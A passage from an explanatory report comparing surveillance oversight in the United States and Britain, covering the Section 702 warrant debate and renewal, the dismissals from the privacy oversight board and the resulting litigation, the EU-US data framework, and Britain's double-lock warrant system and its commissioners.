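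In an October 2025 review of the FBI's searches, the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% compliance in the year to April. He also found that the FBI's internal auditing office was short of staff and that the bureau was merging it into another division. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

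The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to review the opinion for release. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for publication by mid-May, so that senators could read the opinion before voting on renewal. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that he expected to meet the legal deadline. The government missed both dates, and EPIC sued for the document on 24 November. Members of Congress can read classified accounts of the ruling but, as with the phone-records programme, can't discuss them in public.

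### Should a judge approve the search?

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that investigators should not need a separate warrant for information the government has already collected lawfully (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)). Governments of both parties have taken this position. Critics usually reply that the government could collect the brother's email without a warrant only because he is a foreigner abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment does not protect. Maria has Fourth Amendment protection, yet nobody has ever had to justify reading her side of the exchange.

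A federal court accepted that reply in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident charged with supporting terrorism. In 2019 an appeals court held that a query can be a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, even when the collection was lawful, and sent the case back. In January 2025 the trial judge ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for his messages, but she let the prosecution keep the evidence (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*). The ACLU (2026), which supported Hasbajrami when the appeals court heard the case again in April 2026, describes the ruling as the first of its kind. The surveillance court has continued to approve search rules that do not require a warrant.

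Intelligence officials warn that a warrant rule would slow urgent work, but some of the delay is avoidable. Under the Brennan Center's proposal, an agent would need a court order only before reading an American's messages, so a search that found nothing would not need a judge. According to the news digest Briefly, only 28% of the FBI's searches in 2025 returned any results. At that rate, judges would have about 2,100 FBI searches a year to consider, plus those of the other agencies. This is several times the surveillance court's present load of wiretap applications, but fewer than the roughly 2,700 criminal wiretap requests that ordinary judges handled each year between 2008 and 2012. The warrant proposal the House considered in 2024 also had an exception for emergencies.

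The standard of evidence is a harder problem than the delay. Agents often run a search to find out whether there is anything to suspect, and they may not have probable cause yet. If a foreign spy has mentioned Maria's employer, a quick look at her messages might clear her or show that she is in danger. Under a warrant rule, the agent would have to learn more by other means first, and these could be more intrusive than the search. Supporters of a warrant accept this drawback because they don't think the government should read a person's messages to find out whether it has a reason to read them.

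Officials also search for Americans who are victims. If foreign hackers are trying to break into a power company, searching for the company's name may show what the hackers plan to do. An individual FISA order would not help, because the company is not working for a foreign power. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies that asked for them, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. The 2024 proposal would have let the FBI search with the victim's consent, which works if the bureau already knows who the victim is and can safely tell them.

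The government's best-known figure for the programme's value, quoted by NPR according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, is that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on Section 702. This is a good argument for renewing Section 702, but it has little bearing on whether searches for Americans should require a warrant, because the figure covers the whole programme and not those few thousand searches. Officials have published much less about what the searches achieve. In 2023 the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found the evidence for their value thin and recommended requiring court approval for them.

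Opponents of a warrant rule also point to the Carter Page applications, which the surveillance court approved despite 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues that the case supports a warrant rule. The inspector general could count those errors because FBI agents had sworn to a written application, and an FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty. A query leaves only an unsworn log entry. This argument is more persuasive, since having to sign a statement that someone may later check can deter an agent even if the judge is easily convinced.

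But a warrant rule alone would not have stopped agents from using the filters. If agents did not think that picking Maria out of her brother's mailbox was a search, they would not have asked a judge for permission, just as they did not ask a supervisor. The definition of a search, and software that records every search, matter as much as who gives permission.

The House passed an alternative in April 2026 that would have kept approval inside the executive branch. FBI lawyers would have approved searches in place of supervisors, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would have reviewed each search, and an official who knowingly broke the rules could have gone to prison for up to five years. These measures might deter a rogue agent, but the lawyers and reviewers answer to the president.

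### How the sunset clause worked

When Section 702 was about to expire in April 2024, an amendment to add a warrant requirement failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Congress then renewed the power for two years, until 20 April 2026. As that date approached, Congress could not agree on another long renewal.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House: renew for five years with some changes | Failed |
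| 17 April | House: take up an 18-month renewal without changes | Failed |
| 17 April | Both chambers: extend to 30 April | Passed by voice vote |
| 29 April | House: renew for three years without a warrant rule | Passed, 235 to 191 |
| 30 April | House: extend by about six weeks, as the Senate had proposed | Passed, 261 to 111 |
| 5 June | Senate: take up the three-year renewal | Failed, 47 to 52 |
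| 11 June | House: extend by three weeks | Failed, 198 to 218 |

In April the main obstacle was a group of Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections. To win them over, House leaders added a ban on a central bank digital currency to the three-year bill. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader had already said he would not accept the ban.

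In June the main obstacle to renewal was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. House Democrats refused to support any extension unless Trump withdrew the appointment. Pulte had helped set off mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's political enemies, and his new office helps run Section 702. The Brennan Center argues that renewal was in trouble before the appointment, and 19 Republicans voted against the final extension, which had no warrant rule. Even so, the three-week extension would probably have passed without the dispute over Pulte. The sunset clause gave Congress a chance to respond to a change in who would hold the power, which a permanent law would not have done.

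But the collection did not stop, because a transition rule keeps existing court orders and directives in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had approved a new year of collection in March, about a month before the law's original expiry date, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The sunset clause can therefore take up to a year to end collection, depending on when the government last renewed its certifications.

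Some phone companies had indicated they might stop cooperating after a lapse, for fear of lawsuits (Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026)). The transition rule also preserves their protection from liability, and in 2008 the court held that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. In November Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse. The programme has been running throughout, so his testimony is not evidence that the country can do without Section 702.

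If the lapse lasted beyond March, the government would generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages it wanted to collect from an American company. The court could not process hundreds of thousands of applications, and many current targets would not qualify because they aren't agents of a foreign power.

In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could be worse for Americans' privacy than the law it replaced, because the president would set the rules and no court would have to approve them. It could also be challenged, since Congress passed FISA to stop presidents from wiretapping inside the United States on their own authority.

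Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew Section 702 before then, in the lame-duck session. Himes told Republicans to "take the win that's on the table", because a Democratic Congress would produce "a very different 702". Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and thinks he has never been closer to getting them. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA have asked Congress to act by 9 December.

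Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said there was no time to debate Section 702 separately (Macon, 2026, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*). Time is short, but attaching the renewal to the defence bill would also spare members a separate vote on whether to require a warrant, which split the House evenly in 2024. In a letter of 12 November, 27 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of any bill that Congress has to pass. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposes adding it to the defence bill.

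By early December Congress had not renewed Section 702. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and party leaders were considering combining it with a bill to fund the government (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). The House plans to sit until 17 December and the Senate until the 18th. If they leave without renewing Section 702, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out.

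## The US privacy board that lost its quorum

In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that searches for Americans in Section 702 data require a court's approval. When Congress returned to the question in April 2026, the board had one member left, Beth Williams, who had dissented from that recommendation. President Trump had dismissed her three colleagues the year before. The courts are still deciding whether the dismissals were legal, and the answer will affect how independent any American oversight body can be.

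### Access to secrets, but no power to stop anything

The official inquiry into the September 11 attacks proposed the board in 2004, arguing that a government with greater powers needed stronger checks. Congress created it that year but put it inside the Executive Office of the President, where its members served "at the pleasure of the President". White House staff then made more than 200 changes to its first annual report. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits and told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated the board as part of its own staff. Judge Reggie Walton recounts this history in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

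In August 2007 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency. Under its statute, *42 USC 2000ee*, the president nominates a full-time chair and four other members, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board can read classified records and interview officials at any agency, though covert operations are off limits. If an agency refuses to cooperate, the board complains to the head of that agency, who must by law provide access. To get documents from a private company, the board has to ask the attorney general for a subpoena. The attorney general may refuse but must then tell Congress.

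The board can't halt a programme or punish anyone. It reports to the president and Congress at least twice a year, and its reports must include the views of members who disagree and list any measures the government adopted against its advice. Its influence depends on who reads the reports. The USA FREEDOM Act addressed most of the recommendations in the board's 2014 report on phone records. Walton listed five appeals court decisions that drew on the board's work. In one, the Hasbajrami case, the judges took much of their description of Section 702 from the board because many of the government's procedures were secret.

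### Three dismissals by email

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats to say that he would terminate their positions if they did not resign within two days. They were Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. Trump had nominated LeBlanc and Felten during his first term. The official gave no reason, and when LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, the official replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

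The board needs three members for a quorum. One seat was already empty and Franklin's time on the board was due to end on 29 January, which would have left LeBlanc, Felten and Williams, the three it needed. In their lawsuit, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises, LeBlanc and Felten alleged that the dismissals were meant solely to deny the board a quorum. That is possible, but Trump also removed Democrats from several other commissions that year, so he may just have wanted his opponents out.

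According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, but staff could continue work the full board had already approved. At the time of the dismissals, that work included a study of facial recognition in airport security and a new report on Section 702.

During an earlier loss of quorum, POGO, a group that campaigns against government abuses, reported that the board couldn't hire staff because only the chair had that authority and the chair had resigned. The statute now lets the remaining members hire by unanimous vote, so a single remaining member can hire staff alone.

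A president can weaken the board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty as terms expire. Felten's term was also due to end on 29 January 2025, and the law would have let him stay only until January 2026 unless the president reappointed him. Protection from dismissal would therefore have preserved the quorum for about a year. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page mentioned no member other than Williams in mid-November 2026.

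### What a board of one produced

LeBlanc and Felten had predicted that the board would probably not finish its Section 702 report before the law expired in April 2026, but the board's staff published one on 2 April, 18 days before the deadline. The staff found that the programme remained valuable and that the FBI's compliance had improved. They also warned that failing to search for Americans "where appropriate" could leave threats undetected.

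Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules a full board had adopted in October 2024. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, praised the report for explaining how the FBI's filter tool worked and how the bureau now records its use.

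There is no sign that anyone pressed Williams to change her mind. She had opposed a warrant rule in 2023, and she published an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702. But readers in 2026 had only one view and no way to check it, whereas in 2023 they could compare a majority report with a dissent, both by people who had seen the secret files. The staff still criticise agencies. In a later report they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour, though this concerns how well the bureau fights terrorism more than how it treats the public.

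### LeBlanc v. PCLOB

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and the case went to Walton, who had ruled on the NSA's phone-records violations in 2009. The case was difficult because the board's statute doesn't say when the president may remove members. In 2007 Congress deleted the sentence under which members served at the president's pleasure, but it didn't add the clause, common in laws on independent agencies, that allows removal only *for cause*, meaning for a good reason such as misconduct.

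On 21 May 2025 Walton ruled that the law implicitly protected board members from removal. Congress had given them fixed terms, required a balance between the parties and moved the board out of the White House, and the board's work often required it to criticise the president's policies. He concluded that none of this made sense if the president could dismiss members whenever he liked. He ordered the government to treat LeBlanc and Felten as members, which restored the quorum for almost six weeks.

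On 1 July three appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit suspended his order. They held in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit the president's power to remove officials. The Supreme Court has occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and the board only analyses and advises.

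Both readings have some support. It's hard to see why Congress deleted the "pleasure" clause if it wanted members to keep serving at the president's pleasure. But Congress has written for-cause clauses into many other laws and could easily have added one here.

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

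### Does Trump v. Slaughter reach a body that only advises?

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his priorities, although the law allowed removal only for cause. The Supreme Court had upheld that law in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to a legislature's or a court's than to the executive's. Many other independent agencies relied on that precedent.

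On 29 June 2026 the court overruled it by six votes to three. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the officials who use it must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC makes rules, brings cases and judges them, and Roberts counted all of this as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "egregiously wrong" in a dissent that cited 140 years of political practice.

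The ruling does not settle LeBlanc's case, because the appeals judges must first decide whether the board's statute protects its members from dismissal. If it doesn't, Trump was free to dismiss them and the judges won't need to decide the constitutional question. *Slaughter* still makes it harder for LeBlanc to win on the statute, because judges are reluctant to read an unwritten protection into a law when the protection might be unconstitutional.

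If they find a protection against removal, they will have to ask whether the Constitution permits it. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". But the board can't make a rule, bring a case or fine anyone. The president can ignore its advice, so he keeps full control of the executive even if he can't dismiss its members.

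The government's best answer is that the statute places the board within the executive branch and that its members have no superior except the president. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language about removing "his subordinates" at will was "exceptionally broad". Walton had also relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to find the protection constitutional, and that case no longer supports the finding. The board also has little history behind it. When the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception on the same day, it pointed to national banks that date from the country's first decades.

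The reasoning in *Slaughter* fits an enforcement agency much better than an advisory body, so the board could survive it. But LeBlanc must first win on the statute, and three judges have already found that unlikely.

The appeals court heard argument in November 2026 and has yet to rule. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the two members' lawyer relied on the deleted clause and on the board's move out of the White House. A victory for the members would no longer restore the quorum, because Felten's time ran out in January. Only LeBlanc could return, which would bring the board to two members.

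### Who should be able to dismiss a watchdog?

Those who favour presidential control argue that voters can't remove a board member but can vote out the president who is responsible for one. The D.C. Circuit warned that shielding officials from dismissal cuts a "link between the People and their elected President". The worry is reasonable for people who read the country's secrets. If the president couldn't dismiss a member who leaked them or did no work, the public would have no way to respond.

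The objection is that the board exists partly to tell Congress things the president would rather it didn't hear. The threat of dismissal can affect what members write even if no president ever carries it out, so the reader of a favourable report can't tell whether the members believed what they wrote or feared being fired. LeBlanc also asked, in Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025), what would stop Trump from removing new Democratic members too if the Senate confirmed them.

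The argument that an elected president should be free to remove officials is strong when an agency can fine a company or ban a product. It is weaker for a board that can only publish its opinion, because the president can publish a reply. Even if members could be removed only for cause, the president could still dismiss one who leaked secrets or refused to work.

### Other kinds of watchdog

Inspectors general are easier to dismiss than the board's members would be under Walton's ruling. They work inside the agencies they audit, under the general supervision of the agency's head, and the president may remove them. To slow removals, Congress required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving either. They included the inspector general of the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. In September 2025 Ana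 Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, found the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The remaining offices still do useful work, such as the Justice Department inspector general's October 2025 review of the FBI's searches.

Congress could instead move the board's work to an office that answers to Congress. The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. The Constitution bars Congress from controlling officials who carry out the laws, but a body that only investigates and reports doesn't carry them out. Such an office would still need access to the intelligence agencies' files, and the agencies have often resisted the GAO's auditors. A Congress controlled by the president's party might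 also not press the agencies very hard.

Federal judges have the best protection against dismissal, since they serve for life and only Congress can remove them. But a court waits for cases to reach it and has no staff to look for problems, which is why Judge Walton depended on the NSA's own reports in 2009. Britain tries to combine judges' independence with active oversight by putting senior judges in charge of inspecting surveillance as well as approving it.

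### The agreement with the European Union

The dismissals also matter in Europe. When Maria's brother in Lisbon uses an American email service, the company may store his messages in the United States. EU law lets companies transfer data this way freely only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that the other country protects personal data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

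The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and lets Europeans complain to a new Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department. The order gave the oversight board the job of checking whether agencies had adopted the new limits and whether the complaints system worked. The Commission cited this role when it approved the framework. Soon after the dismissals, the Brennan Center (2025) and other civil society groups warned Congress that a weakened board made the framework more likely to fail in European courts.

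Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. On 3 September 2025 the General Court rejected his case. It assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the board still had a quorum, so the later dismissals could not support his case. The judges added that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or repeal its decision if protection declines.

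Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the framework, which was still operating in July 2026. That month, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, met Williams to discuss the board's role in the framework. *Slaughter* may add to the framework's problems, because the FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under it, and the president can now dismiss the FTC's members at will.

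## Britain's double lock and the European court's standards

In Britain, the same office of senior judges approves surveillance warrants and inspects how the agencies use them. A minister decides on each warrant first, and a judge must then approve the decision, an arrangement called the *double lock*. Parliament introduced it in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, three years after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of British and American interception. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the previous system, in which ministers approved warrants alone, and used the case to set standards for bulk interception across Europe.

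### A bulk warrant from application to complaint

Several transatlantic cables come ashore in Cornwall, so Maria's call from Ohio to Lisbon may pass through Britain. If GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wants to intercept the traffic on one of those cables, it applies to the foreign secretary for a *bulk interception warrant*. Only the intelligence services can get this kind of warrant, and its main aim must be to intercept the communications of people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man).

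The foreign secretary has to decide whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. It is *necessary* if the state has a good enough reason to intercept at all. For a bulk warrant the reason must include national security, so fighting ordinary crime is not enough. To judge whether the warrant is *proportionate*, the minister considers whether the intrusion is excessive for what GCHQ hopes to learn, and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. The minister must also list the *operational purposes* for which analysts may examine the material.

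The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a dispute between MI5, the domestic security service, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), where the judges work. It concerned requests to American companies under an agreement between Britain and the United States. An ordinary British wiretap collects up to six months of future messages, but an American company may hand over several years of stored ones. MI5 argued that the judges needed to consider only whether to target the person. IPCO replied that this confused the necessity test with the proportionality test, and it now requires every agency to state how far back a request goes.

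Once the foreign secretary has decided, the warrant goes to one of 13 Judicial Commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges. The prime minister appoints them for three-year terms, but removing one normally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament, so they are better protected than members of the US privacy board. The commissioner reviews the minister's findings using the principles of judicial review, under which a court usually asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it would have made the same one. The commissioners have said they look more closely when privacy is at stake, but the reasons for their decisions are secret. A commissioner who refuses a warrant must explain why in writing, and the minister can then ask the head of the office, Sir Brian Leveson, to decide.

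GCHQ can't start a new bulk interception without this approval, however urgent the case. In an emergency the minister can add an operational purpose to an existing warrant, and a commissioner then has three working days to approve or cancel the change. The rules for targeted warrants are looser, since urgent ones can begin once the minister signs them and then go to a commissioner within three working days. Of the 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024, 264 were urgent.

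Drawing on a 2015 parliamentary report, the European Court of Human Rights described two ways GCHQ handled intercepted traffic. One system covered a very small share of the roughly 100,000 channels that make up the global internet. It compared the traffic with a list of identifiers, such as the email addresses of known targets, and discarded whatever didn't match. The other covered even fewer channels, filtered out the least promising material and ran complex searches on the rest. Analysts could read only what those searches returned.

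Maria and her brother are both abroad, so an analyst can search for either of them without going back to a judge, provided the search is necessary, proportionate and within an operational purpose. If her brother moved to Leeds, the analyst would need a separate warrant, also with a double lock, to pick out and read his messages. This requirement is close to the rule that the US Congress has declined to adopt for Section 702. The British rule depends on where a person is, not on citizenship, and it covers content but not metadata.

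IPCO's inspectors later visit the agencies and read their records. They can compel an agency to hand over documents. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the foreign secretary refused to give Leveson papers cited in applications for secret activities overseas. No public authority had refused him a document before. He used his power to send the new government a formal demand, and it released the papers in September.

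Anyone who suspects interception can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without having to prove that it happened. The tribunal's judges and senior lawyers can see secret files. In 2015, it found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's emails for longer than its own rules allowed. But if the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it won't say whether GCHQ had the person's messages. Britain also has no general duty to tell people that it watched them, so campaign groups have brought many of the important cases.

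### The changes of 2024

Parliament amended the act in April 2024, partly to give the agencies more freedom with *bulk personal datasets*. These are collections of information, such as a passport register, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. The amendments created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner can approve a category of these in advance, and the agency can then add datasets that fit it without asking again.

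IPCO had concerns about how the agencies defined the draft categories they showed it. It also disagreed with a suggestion in a draft government code that expectations of privacy might be lower if an agency used a dataset to build machine-learning models. IPCO thought they might instead be higher, depending on what the model was for.

Another set of rules covers datasets that stay with a private company while an agency searches them. Warrants for these searches need a double lock, but IPCO warned that auditing the searches may be technically impossible. The agencies also don't want the company to have a record of whom they are interested in. As with the FBI's filter tool, searches that leave no record are hard to check.

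### What the commissioner's figures show

In 2024, the latest year with published figures, the commissioners approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered and refused one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants. Across all powers, they refused 13 of roughly 7,200 requests. They asked for clarification in another 93 cases, and in most of these the agency supplied it or revised the application and then got approval. Like the American approval rates, these numbers could reflect either careful applicants or lenient judges.

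There is a more specific reason to doubt how much a judge's approval limits bulk warrants. The agencies cite the full list of operational purposes in the vast majority of them, and when a warrant cites every purpose, approval does little to narrow what analysts may look for. Nobody has ever applied to modify an entry on the list. IPCO has been asking the government whether the entries should be more specific, though it accepts that broad ones may help the agencies respond quickly to a crisis.

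The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. Reported errors can rise because of better checking. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, for example, rose from 43 to 113 because it had begun to audit the reasons staff entered for their searches. Most of the new errors were typing mistakes.

IPCO classed none of the errors as serious, but the legal definition is narrow. A serious error must have caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned, and a breach of human rights isn't enough by itself. Jacques (2022) writes in *Report published on use of covert powers* that in 2020 IPCO investigated 29 possible serious errors and found significant harm in four, all of which involved working out which customer had been using an internet address. The definition works well when the police misread an address and accuse an innocent man, but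 badly when a database holds millions of people's records for too long, since it is hard to show that any one of them suffered. IPCO has to tell people about an error only if it is serious and telling them is in the public interest, so this duty didn't require it to tell anyone in 2024.

Inspectors found that MI5 and GCHQ could not locate a considerable number of USB sticks, tablets and laptops that might have held secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. Both agencies had also invited companies to hand over communications data voluntarily, in breach of an official code. Leveson ruled that this was an error, but he saw merit in the agencies' argument that the rule was unworkable. The government removed the rule from the code in June 2025.

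The home secretary, whose warrants the commissioners review, sets IPCO's budget. The 2025–26 allocation was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

### Why the European court allowed bulk interception

The applicants in *Big Brother Watch* were organisations and individuals who believed, after Snowden's leaks, that GCHQ had probably intercepted their communications. On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, held unanimously that the old British system had violated the right to privacy. The court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), records a second unanimous finding against the way Britain obtained communications data from phone and internet companies.

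But the court did not ban bulk interception. It regarded the technique as vital for finding threats that nobody knows about yet, and gave states wide discretion to decide whether they need it. They have less discretion over how they run it. The court asked for *end-to-end safeguards*, meaning checks at every stage. An independent body must approve the interception at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each later step, and someone independent must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards. National law must clearly define eight matters:

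1. the grounds on which the state may authorise bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which it may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for sharing the material with others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the state must destroy the material
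7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about violations
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can do about violations

The list grew out of six safeguards that the court had developed in earlier surveillance cases. The last two matters on the list are additions, according to Neerhut and Hutson in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law*. The court weighs the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard in one place can partly make up for a weak one elsewhere.

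The court credited Britain with some robust safeguards, including the tribunal, but found three fundamental defects. Ministers approved warrants without any independent check. Warrant applications didn't describe the categories of *selectors*, the search terms GCHQ would apply to the traffic. And analysts could use a selector linked to a particular person, such as Maria's email address, without even internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. A commissioner must now approve any search of bulk material meant to identify a journalist's source.

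The double lock had already fixed the first defect by the time the court ruled. The second is less clearly fixed, because the 2016 act requires a warrant to specify operational purposes rather than categories of selectors, and IPCO is concerned that these purposes are vague.

Five of the 17 judges thought the ruling too permissive in at least one respect. The majority accepted Britain's rules for obtaining intercepted messages from foreign agencies such as the NSA. Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak*, disagreed on that point alone. They saw no good reason to let GCHQ get Maria's emails from the NSA without independent approval if it needs that approval to intercept them itself.

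The fifth judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected to interception without reasonable suspicion and thought the court had opened the gates to "an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He had a point, because the court's requirements are mostly procedural, and a state could meet them all while still copying a great deal of innocent people's traffic. But requiring suspicion of each person would stop agencies from using bulk interception to find people they don't yet suspect. David Anderson, the former terrorism reviewer, examined secret case files in 2016 and concluded that no other method could fully replace bulk interception.

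### What MI5 did not tell the people approving its warrants

Before issuing a bulk warrant, a minister must be satisfied that the agency has proper arrangements for storing and deleting the data. From late 2014, at least one of MI5's computer systems lacked them. Brick Court Chambers, summarising a tribunal ruling of January 2023, reports that as a result MI5 held large amounts of data unlawfully, and that it did not tell the home secretary, who was granting its warrants. MI5 also failed to disclose its mishandling of bulk communications data in earlier litigation.

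According to 11KBW (2023), MI5 conceded that it had broken the rules on retaining and deleting data between 2016 and 2019 and should have reported this to IPCO. It told IPCO only in early 2019, after commissioners had approved warrants without knowing about the problem.

Computer Weekly's *MI5 unlawfully collected and held millions of people’s data* reports that successive home secretaries kept signing warrants after clear indications that MI5 was acting unlawfully. The tribunal found that the Home Office had not made adequate inquiries. Requiring a judge's approval as well as a minister's offers little protection against this kind of failure, since both rely on what the agency tells them. Inspectors could have examined the computer systems themselves, but MI5 eventually raised the matter.

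The tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully, but it refused to quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete data, and it dismissed a wider challenge to the act's safeguards (Euronews (2023)). Suella Braverman, then home secretary, called the failings "historic" and said MI5 had been entitled to hold the data but had kept a small part of it for too long. She may have described the harm fairly, but the outcome gave agencies little reason to fear the consequences of reporting failings to their overseers late.

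MI5 misled the tribunal again in a case about Agent X, an informant whose former partner accused him of abuse. MI5 claimed to have followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying anyone's status as an agent, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that X was an agent. The BBC's evidence showed that MI5's claim was false. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" by MI5. The tribunal's right to see secret files had not been enough, because the tribunal still relied on MI5 for an accurate account of what had happened.

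### The secret notice to Apple

The government's policy is also to neither confirm nor deny that it has issued a *technical capability notice*, an order requiring a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, if necessary by removing encryption it has applied. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* sets out the procedure. The minister consults the company and decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review, which involves a board of industry and government experts, and can then go to the tribunal.

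In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to a customer's data, so it can unlock the data if it receives a warrant. With the setting switched on, only the customer has the keys, so Apple cannot unlock the data. Within weeks of the report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users and said it had never built a backdoor and never would. A later court filing confirmed that the notice sought access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

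IPCO objects to the word "backdoor" because a notice doesn't give the state anyone's data. An agency still needs separate authorisation each time it wants to obtain data. This is an important safeguard against officials who want to browse people's data, but it doesn't address the main technical objection, that a way in for the police may also let in criminals or foreign spies. IPCO is also not neutral on this, since one of its commissioners has to approve every notice.

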